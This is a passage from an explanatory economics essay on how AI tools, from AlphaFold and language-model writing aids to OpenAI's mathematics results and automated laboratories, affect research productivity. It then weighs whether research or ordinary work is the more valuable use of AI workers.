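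The gain in structures was much larger than the gain in papers. AlphaFold users published only 2.5 percent more papers, and laboratories that used it published 5.1 percent more. Users of several other recent structural biology methods had similar gains, so these figures may partly reflect the kind of scientist who adopts new methods early.

AlphaFold may have affected output even though the total number of deposited structures stayed flat. Everyone got access at once, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it, and deposits might have fallen. Counting structures also gives easy and hard ones equal weight. Sun and colleagues found that structures in papers citing AlphaFold tended to be based on blurrier experimental data, which suggests that researchers used it on harder proteins. The final structures were no worse than others made from equally blurry data.

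### New proteins or familiar ones

Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold led experimenters toward unfamiliar proteins. Sun and colleagues counted a structure as novel if no previously solved protein shared roughly 70 percent or more of its sequence. Before AlphaFold, the share of structures that were novel was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after the release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend.

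A fall of 1.2 points a year comes to 4.2 points over three and a half years, so nearly all of the estimated gain is a decline that didn't happen. The result depends on assuming that the decline would otherwise have continued at the same pace. Two other findings support a role for AlphaFold. The change appeared only among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with reasonable confidence, and papers that didn't cite AlphaFold showed no clear change in trend. The second finding is weaker evidence, because scientists who study unfamiliar proteins need predictions more and so have more reason to cite AlphaFold. Sun and colleagues add that laboratories were also resuming normal work after the pandemic.

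Mohnen and Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. Experimental deposits rose 41 percent for a fully covered protein relative to one with no usable prediction. Deposits on proteins that already had an experimental structure rose 64 percent, while first structures did not increase. The proteins that researchers did solve for the first time were more often close relatives of proteins already in the archive.

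Mohnen and Gans argue that AlphaFold's predictions make experiments that only find a protein's basic shape less valuable, because the predictions already supply most of the answer. They argue that the predictions also make more detailed experiments cheaper, such as those that show a protein changing shape or holding a drug molecule. They found more of these detailed structures and fewer structures with previously unknown overall shapes. They warn that having fewer new shapes could hold back later AI systems, which learn from experimental structures and need examples from unexplored parts of biology.

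Other evidence on which proteins experimenters choose is just as mixed. *AI in the Lab* (Jerry Qian, 2026), as Hill and Stein summarize it, finds that researchers moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well, especially those in little demand from other scientists. Hill and Stein found almost no change. AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins that experimenters chose fell by one point on a 100-point scale, compared with a typical spread of more than ten points.

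These studies draw on the same archive but make different comparisons. Qian compared proteins within narrow classes, while Hill and Stein averaged over all of them, so researchers could have moved away from the best-predicted proteins in each class without changing the overall average much. The results of Sun and colleagues and those of Mohnen and Gans are harder to reconcile, because both studies found the largest response among well-predicted proteins, but in opposite directions. Until someone applies both methods to the same definition of a new protein, neither result is a safe basis for concluding that AI broadens or narrows experimental work.

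### Whether breakthroughs exhaust their own ideas

A research tool could also open up new subjects at first and narrow a field later. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that this happens because researchers crowd into the successful approach and neglect the ideas that the next breakthrough would need. They therefore attribute part of the fall in research productivity to how researchers divide their attention, whereas growth models usually attribute it to the remaining ideas being harder to find.

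Lu and colleagues tracked ideas in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, treating each noun in a paper's title or summary as an idea. They counted an idea as established when at least ten papers used it in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. The number of live ideas grew after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and again after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Each time, the number later fell below the plateau of a standard growth curve. The shortfall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. It seems to be starting even earlier in the current period of large language models, though Lu and colleagues say they need more years of data to be sure.

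The claim that stronger breakthroughs exhaust their ideas faster is therefore based on two completed cycles and one unfinished one. To test whether the pattern was limited to computer science, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. New ideas first rose and fell around the time that cryo-electron microscopy spread. This method images frozen proteins and reached near-atomic detail in the 2010s. A second, much smaller peak followed AlphaFold. But the total number of live ideas grew strongly. Lu and colleagues attribute this growth to AlphaFold reviving research on old problems that had been too hard to solve.

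This replication supports the idea of cycles better than the claim in the paper's title. AlphaFold's main effect in these data was a revival, and new ideas began rising again in 2024, though Lu and colleagues can only guess why. The second peak is also hard to credit to AlphaFold's predictions, because the rise began in late 2018, when only the first, much less accurate version existed.

Nouns are also an imprecise measure of ideas. A new name for an old technique counts as a new idea, while an important discovery about a familiar protein may add no new noun. The structural biology data begin in 2010, so a word that scientists had used since the 1990s could look new when it first appeared in the data.

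If Lu and colleagues are right that the cause is researchers all pursuing the same approach, funders can help by paying some of them to work on something else. In the growth models, the cause is that easy ideas run out, so a field needs more research or better methods.

### One automated step in a long chain

Experimenters produced 130,000 distinct protein structures in about fifty years. AlphaFold had produced more than 200 million predictions by July 2022, about 1,500 times as many. If a predicted structure counts as an idea, research productivity in structural biology increased enormously. The later steps changed much less. Basic research on the affected proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to other proteins, and early drug testing showed no detectable change. This is roughly what the bottleneck models predict when one task becomes very fast and the others stay slow.

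In drug development, the direct time saving can be small. Suppose a drug takes 12 years from the first laboratory work to approval, and one of those years goes to finding the target's structure. Making that step instantaneous would cut the total by about 8 percent, to 11 years. The saving is smaller if biologists would have studied the protein's role in disease during the same year, as they often do.

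This calculation leaves out projects that nobody would have started without a prediction. Few laboratories would spend $100,000 on the structure of an obscure protein to see whether it was interesting. They can now look at a free prediction first, and Pauli's work on fertilization suggests that this sometimes leads to a discovery. For such proteins, AlphaFold's value depends on how many new projects it makes possible and how many of them succeed.

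AlphaFold also hasn't fully automated the step it is famous for, since researchers still run experiments to see proteins change shape or bind to a drug. Richardson (2026) points out in *AI and science are colliding* that AlphaFold covers only a narrow part of the research behind a new drug, and expects larger effects from more flexible AI tools that handle several related tasks and from software that connects them to automated laboratories. That fits Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence about very capable tools with a single use, but much weaker evidence about AI systems that could do most of a biologist's work.

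Three years of data are also too few to tell a lasting bottleneck from a delay. By 2024, papers on the role of previously unsolved proteins in disease had risen by at least 60 percent relative to those on solved proteins. If a lack of such knowledge was holding back drug research, chemists should soon test more molecules against these proteins. If testing stays flat for another five or ten years while that knowledge accumulates, something else is probably limiting it.

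## What language models and AI agents have done to research output

Language models can do many research tasks, including searching the literature, writing code, drafting papers and proving theorems, so they come closer to Amodei's virtual biologist than AlphaFold, which does one task very well. Most large studies of AI's effect on research count papers because that is easy to do, but the counts are hard to interpret. Mathematics offers more direct evidence, because a computer can check many of the results.

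### Preprints written with a language model

Scientists who start writing with a language model go on to post many more papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

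To detect AI use, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how the word choice changed. They then looked for the same changes in later abstracts, and counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that scored above a threshold. Adopters posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted. These figures exclude papers on AI itself, a field that was growing quickly anyway.

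As with the newcomers' gains in the Kinect study, the size of the increase is doubtful because an author has to post a paper to count as an adopter. Suppose language models had no effect on output and the detector flagged one abstract in five at random. An author who posted ten papers would have an 89 percent chance of being counted as an adopter, while an author who posted one would have a 20 percent chance. Matching authors on their earlier output can't remove a difference that arises later. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Some errors make the increase look smaller instead, since authors who heavily edit a model's text go undetected and are counted in the comparison group.

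Differences between groups of authors are better evidence that the models had some effect. The increase ranged from 43 percent on arXiv to 89 percent on bioRxiv among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24 to 46 percent among scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. One would expect this pattern if the models mainly saved people the work of writing in a second language, so much of the gain may have come from faster writing rather than faster research.

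Kusumegi and colleagues also found that papers with longer sentences and words were more likely to be published in a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex prose has thus become a bad sign in AI-assisted papers, though this doesn't establish that such papers are worse on average. The change makes editors' work harder, because they can no longer use good writing as a rough guide to which papers deserve attention.

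### Forty years of AI in the natural sciences

A second large study covers a much longer period and mostly a different kind of AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods from their titles and abstracts, and it flagged 310,957, or 0.75 percent. Compared with experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of flagged papers that did use AI with the share of AI papers that the model found.

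Most of the methods are older techniques for finding patterns in data, though language models are among the most common. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when researchers use chatbots to help write papers.

Scientists who used AI published about 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Selection alone could produce a gap of that size. If 90 scientists each published one paper a year, 10 each published ten, and a small number of papers were labeled "AI" at random, the average scientist would publish 1.9 papers a year. The average scientist with a labeled paper would publish about 5.7, three times as many, because prolific scientists have ten times as many chances to receive a label. AI would have had no effect on output. Hao and colleagues found that the gap persisted among scientists with similar early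 careers, and infer that AI contributes to it, but they concede that they cannot fully establish the cause.

Team size comes closer to measuring research productivity because it reflects some of the effort behind a paper. Papers that used AI had 5.6 authors on average, compared with 6.9 for other papers, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. If the papers were otherwise equal, output per author would be about 24 percent higher for those that used AI. But the papers that used AI may have relied more on existing data, which takes fewer people to analyze than new data takes to collect, and their author counts would leave out the people who collected it.

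Hao and colleagues also conclude that AI narrows science as a whole. They used software to map papers so that those on similar subjects lie close together, then took equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers and measured how far each sample spread from its center. The AI samples spread 4.63 percent less. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that AI papers less often start a connected new field.

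AI papers clustered where data were abundant. That supports the worry that scientists neglect questions with little data, but the comparison doesn't show that science became narrower. Papers that use any one method will probably cover less ground than papers that use all the others, even if no scientist changed subject to use it. To show narrowing, a study would have to follow whole fields before and after AI arrived. A 4.63 percent difference in less than 1 percent of papers is also weak evidence about all of science.

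Language models may broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, visitors who reached arXiv through Bing began opening more books and more recent, less-cited papers than visitors from Google did. Authors who adopted language models also cited somewhat newer work. Hao and colleagues could still be right about topics, because scientists can find a wider range of papers without studying a wider range of subjects.

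### A withdrawn study of materials discovery

Paper counts cannot show whether AI leads to more useful products. For several months, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to show that AI does. The paper described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, it claimed that teams with the tool produced 44 percent more new materials and 17 percent more product innovations, and filed 39 percent more patents.

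Aidan Toner-Rodgers was an economics doctoral student at MIT, and two of the university's leading economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, *The Economist* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it, and the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service referred to it. Acemoglu and Autor later doubted the research and reported their concerns, and MIT carried out a confidential review.

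In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and it asked for the paper's withdrawal. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings. The preprint archive removed the paper four days later. Privacy law kept MIT from publishing the details of its review.

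The paper's more specific conclusions also lost their support. Toner-Rodgers had claimed that AI automated 57 percent of the work of generating ideas, that the best scientists gained most because they could tell good suggestions from bad ones, and that 82 percent of scientists enjoyed their work less. Each claim may still be true, but earlier research tools seem to have helped less established researchers most, and this paper is no longer a reason to expect AI to do the opposite. The studies of preprints and AI papers cannot replace it, because neither follows discoveries through to patents and products.

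### Hundreds of open problems in mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made at least partial progress on about 9 percent of them. This rate can be calculated because the number of attempts is known, whereas histories of great discoveries leave out the failures. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

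According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, single exceptions that disprove a conjecture. One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. The model's 199-page proof rules them out in a quarter of that region.

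About 45 percent of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A version that carelessly uses Lean's natural numbers instead is false, because they include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and for some of those it proves only an intermediate result.

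OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. According to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal in advanced mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, though the first few days would not have revealed every error in the papers without code.

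The results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues convert that very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem with progress. By Bloom and colleagues' method, with graduate pay at $100,000, even $4 million amounts to 40 effective researchers for one year. Forty mathematicians would be very unlikely to make progress on 372 open problems in a year.

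The calculation leaves out the cost of developing the model, choosing the problems and checking the answers. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing. Even so, if a solved problem counts as an idea, research productivity in this part of mathematics has risen enormously. Benjamin Jones expected the largest gains in fields like this one, where nearly all of the work is thinking.

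In November OpenAI released a paper on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. The paper claims the minimum is 9/4, and a computer has checked part of the proof, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). If the proof holds, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. The exponent describes only how the work grows for very large matrices, so a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes people use. A proof that no lower exponent is possible would save researchers the effort of looking for one, though counts of inventions would not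 include that benefit.

None of this has yet affected the economy. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. One of them is a slightly faster method for a common calculation called the Fourier transform, and he did not expect anyone to use it soon. But he was confident that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas would find uses for some of them, which fits Weitzman's view of what limits growth. Aaronson added that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI. If AI does that well, human understanding need not be a bottleneck.

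### When papers become cheap

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting, up from about 800 for each of the previous two. Research productivity would have doubled if the same number of people had written these papers in the same time and the average paper had contained as much new knowledge as before. But in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's program committee attributed the increase to AI, which it said had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, published the submissions with their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining each one.

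A paper count is a reasonable measure of ideas only while papers take a lot of work to write. Suppose a researcher has two important results and eight minor ones in a year. If each paper takes three months, the researcher can write only four, and will probably choose the two important results and two minor ones. If AI cuts the time to one month, the researcher can write up all ten. The paper count rises 2.5-fold, but the number of important results is still two. The count would also rise if AI had helped to find more important results, so it can't distinguish the two cases. OpenAI's release is similarly ambiguous, since its 722 manuscripts concern only 372 problems.

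More papers also require more checking. If the number of reviewers stays the same, doubling submissions halves the time available for each one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. It also cites a model in which AI saves researchers time on routine tasks but creates new tasks, such as verifying its output, so researchers may end up working more.

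Castellacci and colleagues report gains on some measures of research productivity but not others. Papers per researcher have risen, AI-assisted work receives a growing share of citations, and experiments show faster writing and coding. They report no similar gains in novelty or breakthroughs, but the studies they cite for this appeared between 2011 and 2023 and used data from before ChatGPT. One of them is the disputed study of disruptive papers. These studies show that science could produce more papers without more breakthroughs in the past, but they don't measure the effects of language models.

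### AI research on AI

AI companies use their own models to do research on better models. If that works, each generation of models helps produce the next one sooner. The speed-up is hard to measure because nobody can observe how quickly the same company would have advanced without AI.

Controlled trials avoid this problem for small tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues, at the research organization METR, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects the programmers knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

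METR reported a second trial, with newer tools, in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. But many programmers withheld tasks they refused to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where it helped most, so the trial may have understated the gain. Both trials used much weaker tools than the agents of late 2026, and neither measured AI research. Their most lasting result may be that programmers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with estimates based on researchers' impressions.

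AI also speeds up research as a whole by less than it speeds up programming, because the other steps then limit the pace. If coding takes up 40 percent of the time on a project and AI makes coding five times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the time may go to choosing experiments and waiting for them to run on scarce computers.

Research output can also be measured by the models it produces. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same amount of computing, has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Outside Anthropic, Ho and colleagues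 estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

Algorithmic progress resembles TFP in growth accounting, because it is the improvement that more computing does not explain. It shows that ideas matter a great deal in AI, but not whether people or AI produced them. AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more computers for experiments, and either could speed up algorithmic progress without help from AI. But Kaplan described computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If so, a company with unlimited AI researchers would soon run short of computers to test their ideas.

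In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. This was its main evidence for forecasting that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive much earlier. The estimate depends on an assumption about how fast the laboratory would have advanced without AI, so it is less reliable than a randomized trial of the same size would be. However, it covers the pace of a whole research program, which is what matters, while the trials measured individual programming tasks.

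### Results that need experiments

A mathematician with a computer can discard wrong proofs with little effort. The 9 percent success rate in OpenAI's release would have been much less useful in a field where every attempt needed an experiment. If each of 4,000 proposals took a $100,000 experiment to test, finding the 372 good ones would cost $400 million, or more than $1 million per good proposal. A laboratory that could run ten such experiments a month would need about 33 years. In those fields, AI has to raise the share of proposals that work, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model, or make experiments cheaper.

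Software and much of AI research fall between these cases, since a computer can run the tests but large tests need a lot of computing power. AI's effect on mathematics and programming is therefore a poor guide to how much it will speed up medicine or materials science.

Automated laboratories could make experiments cheaper. Hao and colleagues note that systems driven by ChatGPT have already helped some chemists and materials scientists run more experiments, and they argue that AI will open new fields only if it helps scientists gather new kinds of data. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for robots to test. The aim was to produce a protein without living cells, and the best mixture cut the cost by about 40 percent. The experiment covered only one protein and a process that robots can repeat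 quickly. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the model, because there was no comparison in which people chose the mixtures for the same robots.

Results from robotic experiments still need checking. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reanalyzed the data the following year and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misidentified known compounds. In mathematics, a proof checker would have caught a comparable error immediately.

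Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. A five-year patient trial takes five years however quickly AI designs the drug, and a corn breeder who needs four generations of inbred plants has to wait for them to grow. AI can help by choosing better drugs and plants to test, or by finding an early sign that predicts the final result. But researchers can learn whether an early sign is reliable only by comparing it with what eventually happens to patients or crops.

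## Whether research is the most valuable use of AI

AI can speed up some kinds of research, but the same computers could also keep accounts, answer customers or read medical scans. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all expect much of AI's benefit to come through science. Testing whether research is the most valuable use of AI requires comparing what AI workers would add in research with what they would add elsewhere.

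### The case for research

An AI system that does one accountant's job produces one accountant's output, and only while it is running. If it instead finds a way to make cement with 1 percent less fuel, every cement plant can use the method at the same time, and engineers can later improve on it.

Much of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated that private firms' research has a social return of about 55 percent a year, the figure Fieldhouse and Mertens also used for private research in their comparison. If an ordinary machine returns 10 percent, moving a dollar from machines to research raises its return to society more than fivefold, though the firm that spends it may earn no more. Firms therefore tend to do too little research, and extra AI researchers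 would be worth more than their wages suggest.

The benefits of research also accumulate. If discoveries add 1 percent to output every year, output is 35 percent higher after 30 years, while a one-time saving of 1 percent is still worth only 1 percent. Even if ideas get harder to find, people keep the benefit of the ones they already have.

### Erdil and Barnett's argument

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute that research is the most valuable use of AI. They accept that using a technology to do all research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think the same technology would be worth more in ordinary work.

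In the growth accounts, research explains about 20 percent of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988. Capital deepening accounts for half of productivity growth and private research for a tenth, a ratio of five to one. American businesses invest in capital and research in the same ratio, about $5 trillion and $1 trillion a year, so the spending seems to match the benefits.

Erdil and Barnett point out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. A 1 percent increase in labor raises output by about 0.6 percent, which they think is around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. Even if research produced all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a 1 percent increase in research would raise output by about 0.3 percent, half the effect of labor. They conclude that automating the work the economy spends the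 most on would create the most economic value.

Finally, they argue that a researcher's job requires so many different abilities that an AI system able to do all of it could already do most other jobs. They expect automation to spread through ordinary work first. This would enlarge the economy, making possible more investment and more learning from experience, and growth might reach ten times its present rate.

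### What the past can show

Research's share of past growth depends on how strongly research affects output and how fast research grew. To predict the effect of a much larger increase in research, we need to isolate the strength of its effect. In Growiec and colleagues' data, the stock of past research grew 3.4 percent a year. If research contributed 0.4 percentage points of annual growth, a 1 percent increase in that stock raises output by about 0.12 percent (0.4 divided by 3.4). As Erdil and Barnett say, that is one fifth of the effect of a 1 percent increase in labor, which raises output by 0.6 percent.

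The 20 percent figure leaves out the capital that firms add in response to discoveries. Including it raises research's share to nearly a third, but this barely changes the comparison with labor, because firms also buy more machines when they have more workers.

The five-to-one match between spending and benefits can't show that the United States spends the right amount on research. The figure for private research counts only spillovers, and a company has no reason to spend money for its competitors' benefit. Epoch AI acknowledges that spillovers could make research more valuable than spending on it suggests, but finds it hard to believe that they could account for most TFP growth, since TFP varies between countries and over time for many other reasons.

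The answer also depends on what counts as research. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) include software, design, marketing and new business processes along with scientific research. These activities make up 10 to 15 percent of output in advanced economies, several times the share of formal R&D. If AI raised productivity growth in these activities by 4 percentage points, it would directly add about half a percentage point to growth in the whole economy, and more as other firms invested in the improved software and designs.

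Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Part of their evidence is that making and using software accounted for half of the 2 percent annual growth in American labor productivity from 2017 to 2024. Much of that software had nothing to do with AI, so this is stronger evidence for the importance of software than for the importance of AI. Their framework also counts a program that writes advertisements as an innovation tool, while Erdil and Barnett would call it ordinary automation.

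### How many AI workers there are

The figures of 0.3 and 0.6 are the effects of equal percentage increases in research and labor. But research employs far fewer people, so increasing it by 1 percent takes only about a twentieth as many AI workers as increasing labor by 1 percent. An additional AI worker therefore adds about ten times as much in research as elsewhere (20 × 0.3 / 0.6), and still four times as much with the lower estimate of 0.12.

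Suppose that 100 million people do ordinary work, 5 million do research, and AI workers are exactly as good as people at both. The table shows output, as a multiple of its original level, if all the AI workers do ordinary work or if they all do research.

| AI workers | All in research, effect 0.3 | All in research, effect 0.12 | All in ordinary work, effect 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.056 | 1.022 | 1.006 |
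| 10 million | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 100 million | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 billion | 9.8 | 2.5 | 16 |

Research is the better use of AI workers while they are scarce, but once there are billions, ordinary work adds more because the research workforce has already been multiplied many times over. With these effects and a very large supply, output is highest when between a sixth and a third of all workers, human and AI, do research, compared with about 5 percent in the example before AI arrives. On Erdil and Barnett's numbers, therefore, most AI workers should do ordinary work, but research should get a much larger share of the workforce than it has now.

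The table overstates the value of research in two ways. First, it shows the eventual effect, which takes decades to arrive. With β at 3, only about half of the gain from doubling research effort arrives within 23 years, while an extra accountant is useful immediately. Second, the estimates of 0.3 and 0.12 measure the effect of giving laboratories more equipment as well as more researchers. If staff account for half of the effect, an extra researcher is worth two to five times as much as an extra ordinary worker, rather than four to ten times.

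### The abilities research requires

To show how varied research jobs are, Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI used O*NET, an American survey of what people do at work. It lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that a system with only abstract reasoning could do six of them, such as writing papers and grant applications. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and found that much of the work required physical presence or complicated use of a computer.

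Some of their judgments are debatable. They treat planning and directing studies of disease as work that can't be done through abstract reasoning, although much of it is reading, thinking and writing instructions. Handling toxic materials safely is essential, but it rarely limits how much a laboratory discovers.

AI can also be valuable without doing a whole job. Machines that did six of 14 equally expensive tasks perfectly would nearly double the pace of research, by Benjamin Jones's method, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and that people make up two thirds of research costs. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right about when AI will be able to do everything a medical scientist does, a large part of the benefit could come years earlier.

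### The prediction and the events of 2026

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate a large share of conventional jobs first, and would greatly accelerate science only after it had mastered messy real-world work. In mathematics, the research advances came first. OpenAI's model made progress on hundreds of open problems in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function. The first computer-checked version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which Anthropic then used Claude to shorten to 76,000.

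Ordinary jobs have proved harder to automate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to surpass people by 2030, but argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is naive to think a model like GPT-6 can automate all office work. Patel thinks the models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. Automation of physical work is further behind. Erdil's list of what AI would be able to do in 2027 included folding laundry at about human speed.

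But mathematics is a tiny part of the economy, so Erdil and Barnett could be right about where most of the value lies even if they are wrong about which work AI masters first.

In laboratory science, their prediction has held up so far. AlphaFold didn't replace experiments, and robots have sped up only a few repetitive ones.

Software is harder to classify, because programming is both an ordinary job and a large part of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, mostly tests of what models can do, may not reflect how much of their research AI companies have automated. It suggests tracking, among other things, the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. If AI is taking over researchers' tasks, companies should be spending relatively more on computers and less on pay. But the capital share would also rise if companies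 simply ran larger experiments, so it should be read alongside other measures.

There is some evidence that ordinary uses of AI already raise productivity. The think tank ITIF describes a study of firms from 2018 to 2024 by Tania Babina and co-authors. When a firm's share of workers with AI skills grew by one standard deviation more, its sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more over the six years, or about 1 point a year. However, firms that were already doing well may have hired more AI specialists, and some of those specialists probably worked on research.

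### Bottlenecks in the rest of the economy

Slow steps limit ordinary work as well as research. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the ceiling formula for research to the whole economy, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. The tasks that software performs account for about 2 percent of American output. If AI did them with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 1 percent. If AI did the same for all office work that could be done remotely, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20 percent. With the same remote work automated, output would rise by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75.

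This is a problem for Erdil and Barnett's comparison, because the figure of 0.6 for labor's effect applies when workers of every kind become more plentiful. A billion AI office workers would not help much if the number of nurses and electricians stayed the same. Their case for broad automation is much stronger if AI can also do physical work.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed the models in which machines do practically all work, and their conclusions support Erdil and Barnett. Fully automating production would greatly increase growth even if research stayed as it is, because machines could then build more machines. For example, if every machine could build a copy of itself in five years, and people used all of them to do so, the number of machines would grow about 15 percent a year without any new ideas. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone.

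Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of American TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The main benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. This shows how valuable automating ordinary work has been, but the machines improved because people did research on them, so automation and research are not separate sources of growth.

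Jones and Tonetti measured automation for this estimate in an unusual way, by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. If the true rate of automation was half the rate implied by ChatGPT's answers, the machines' minimum advantage for private business as a whole falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

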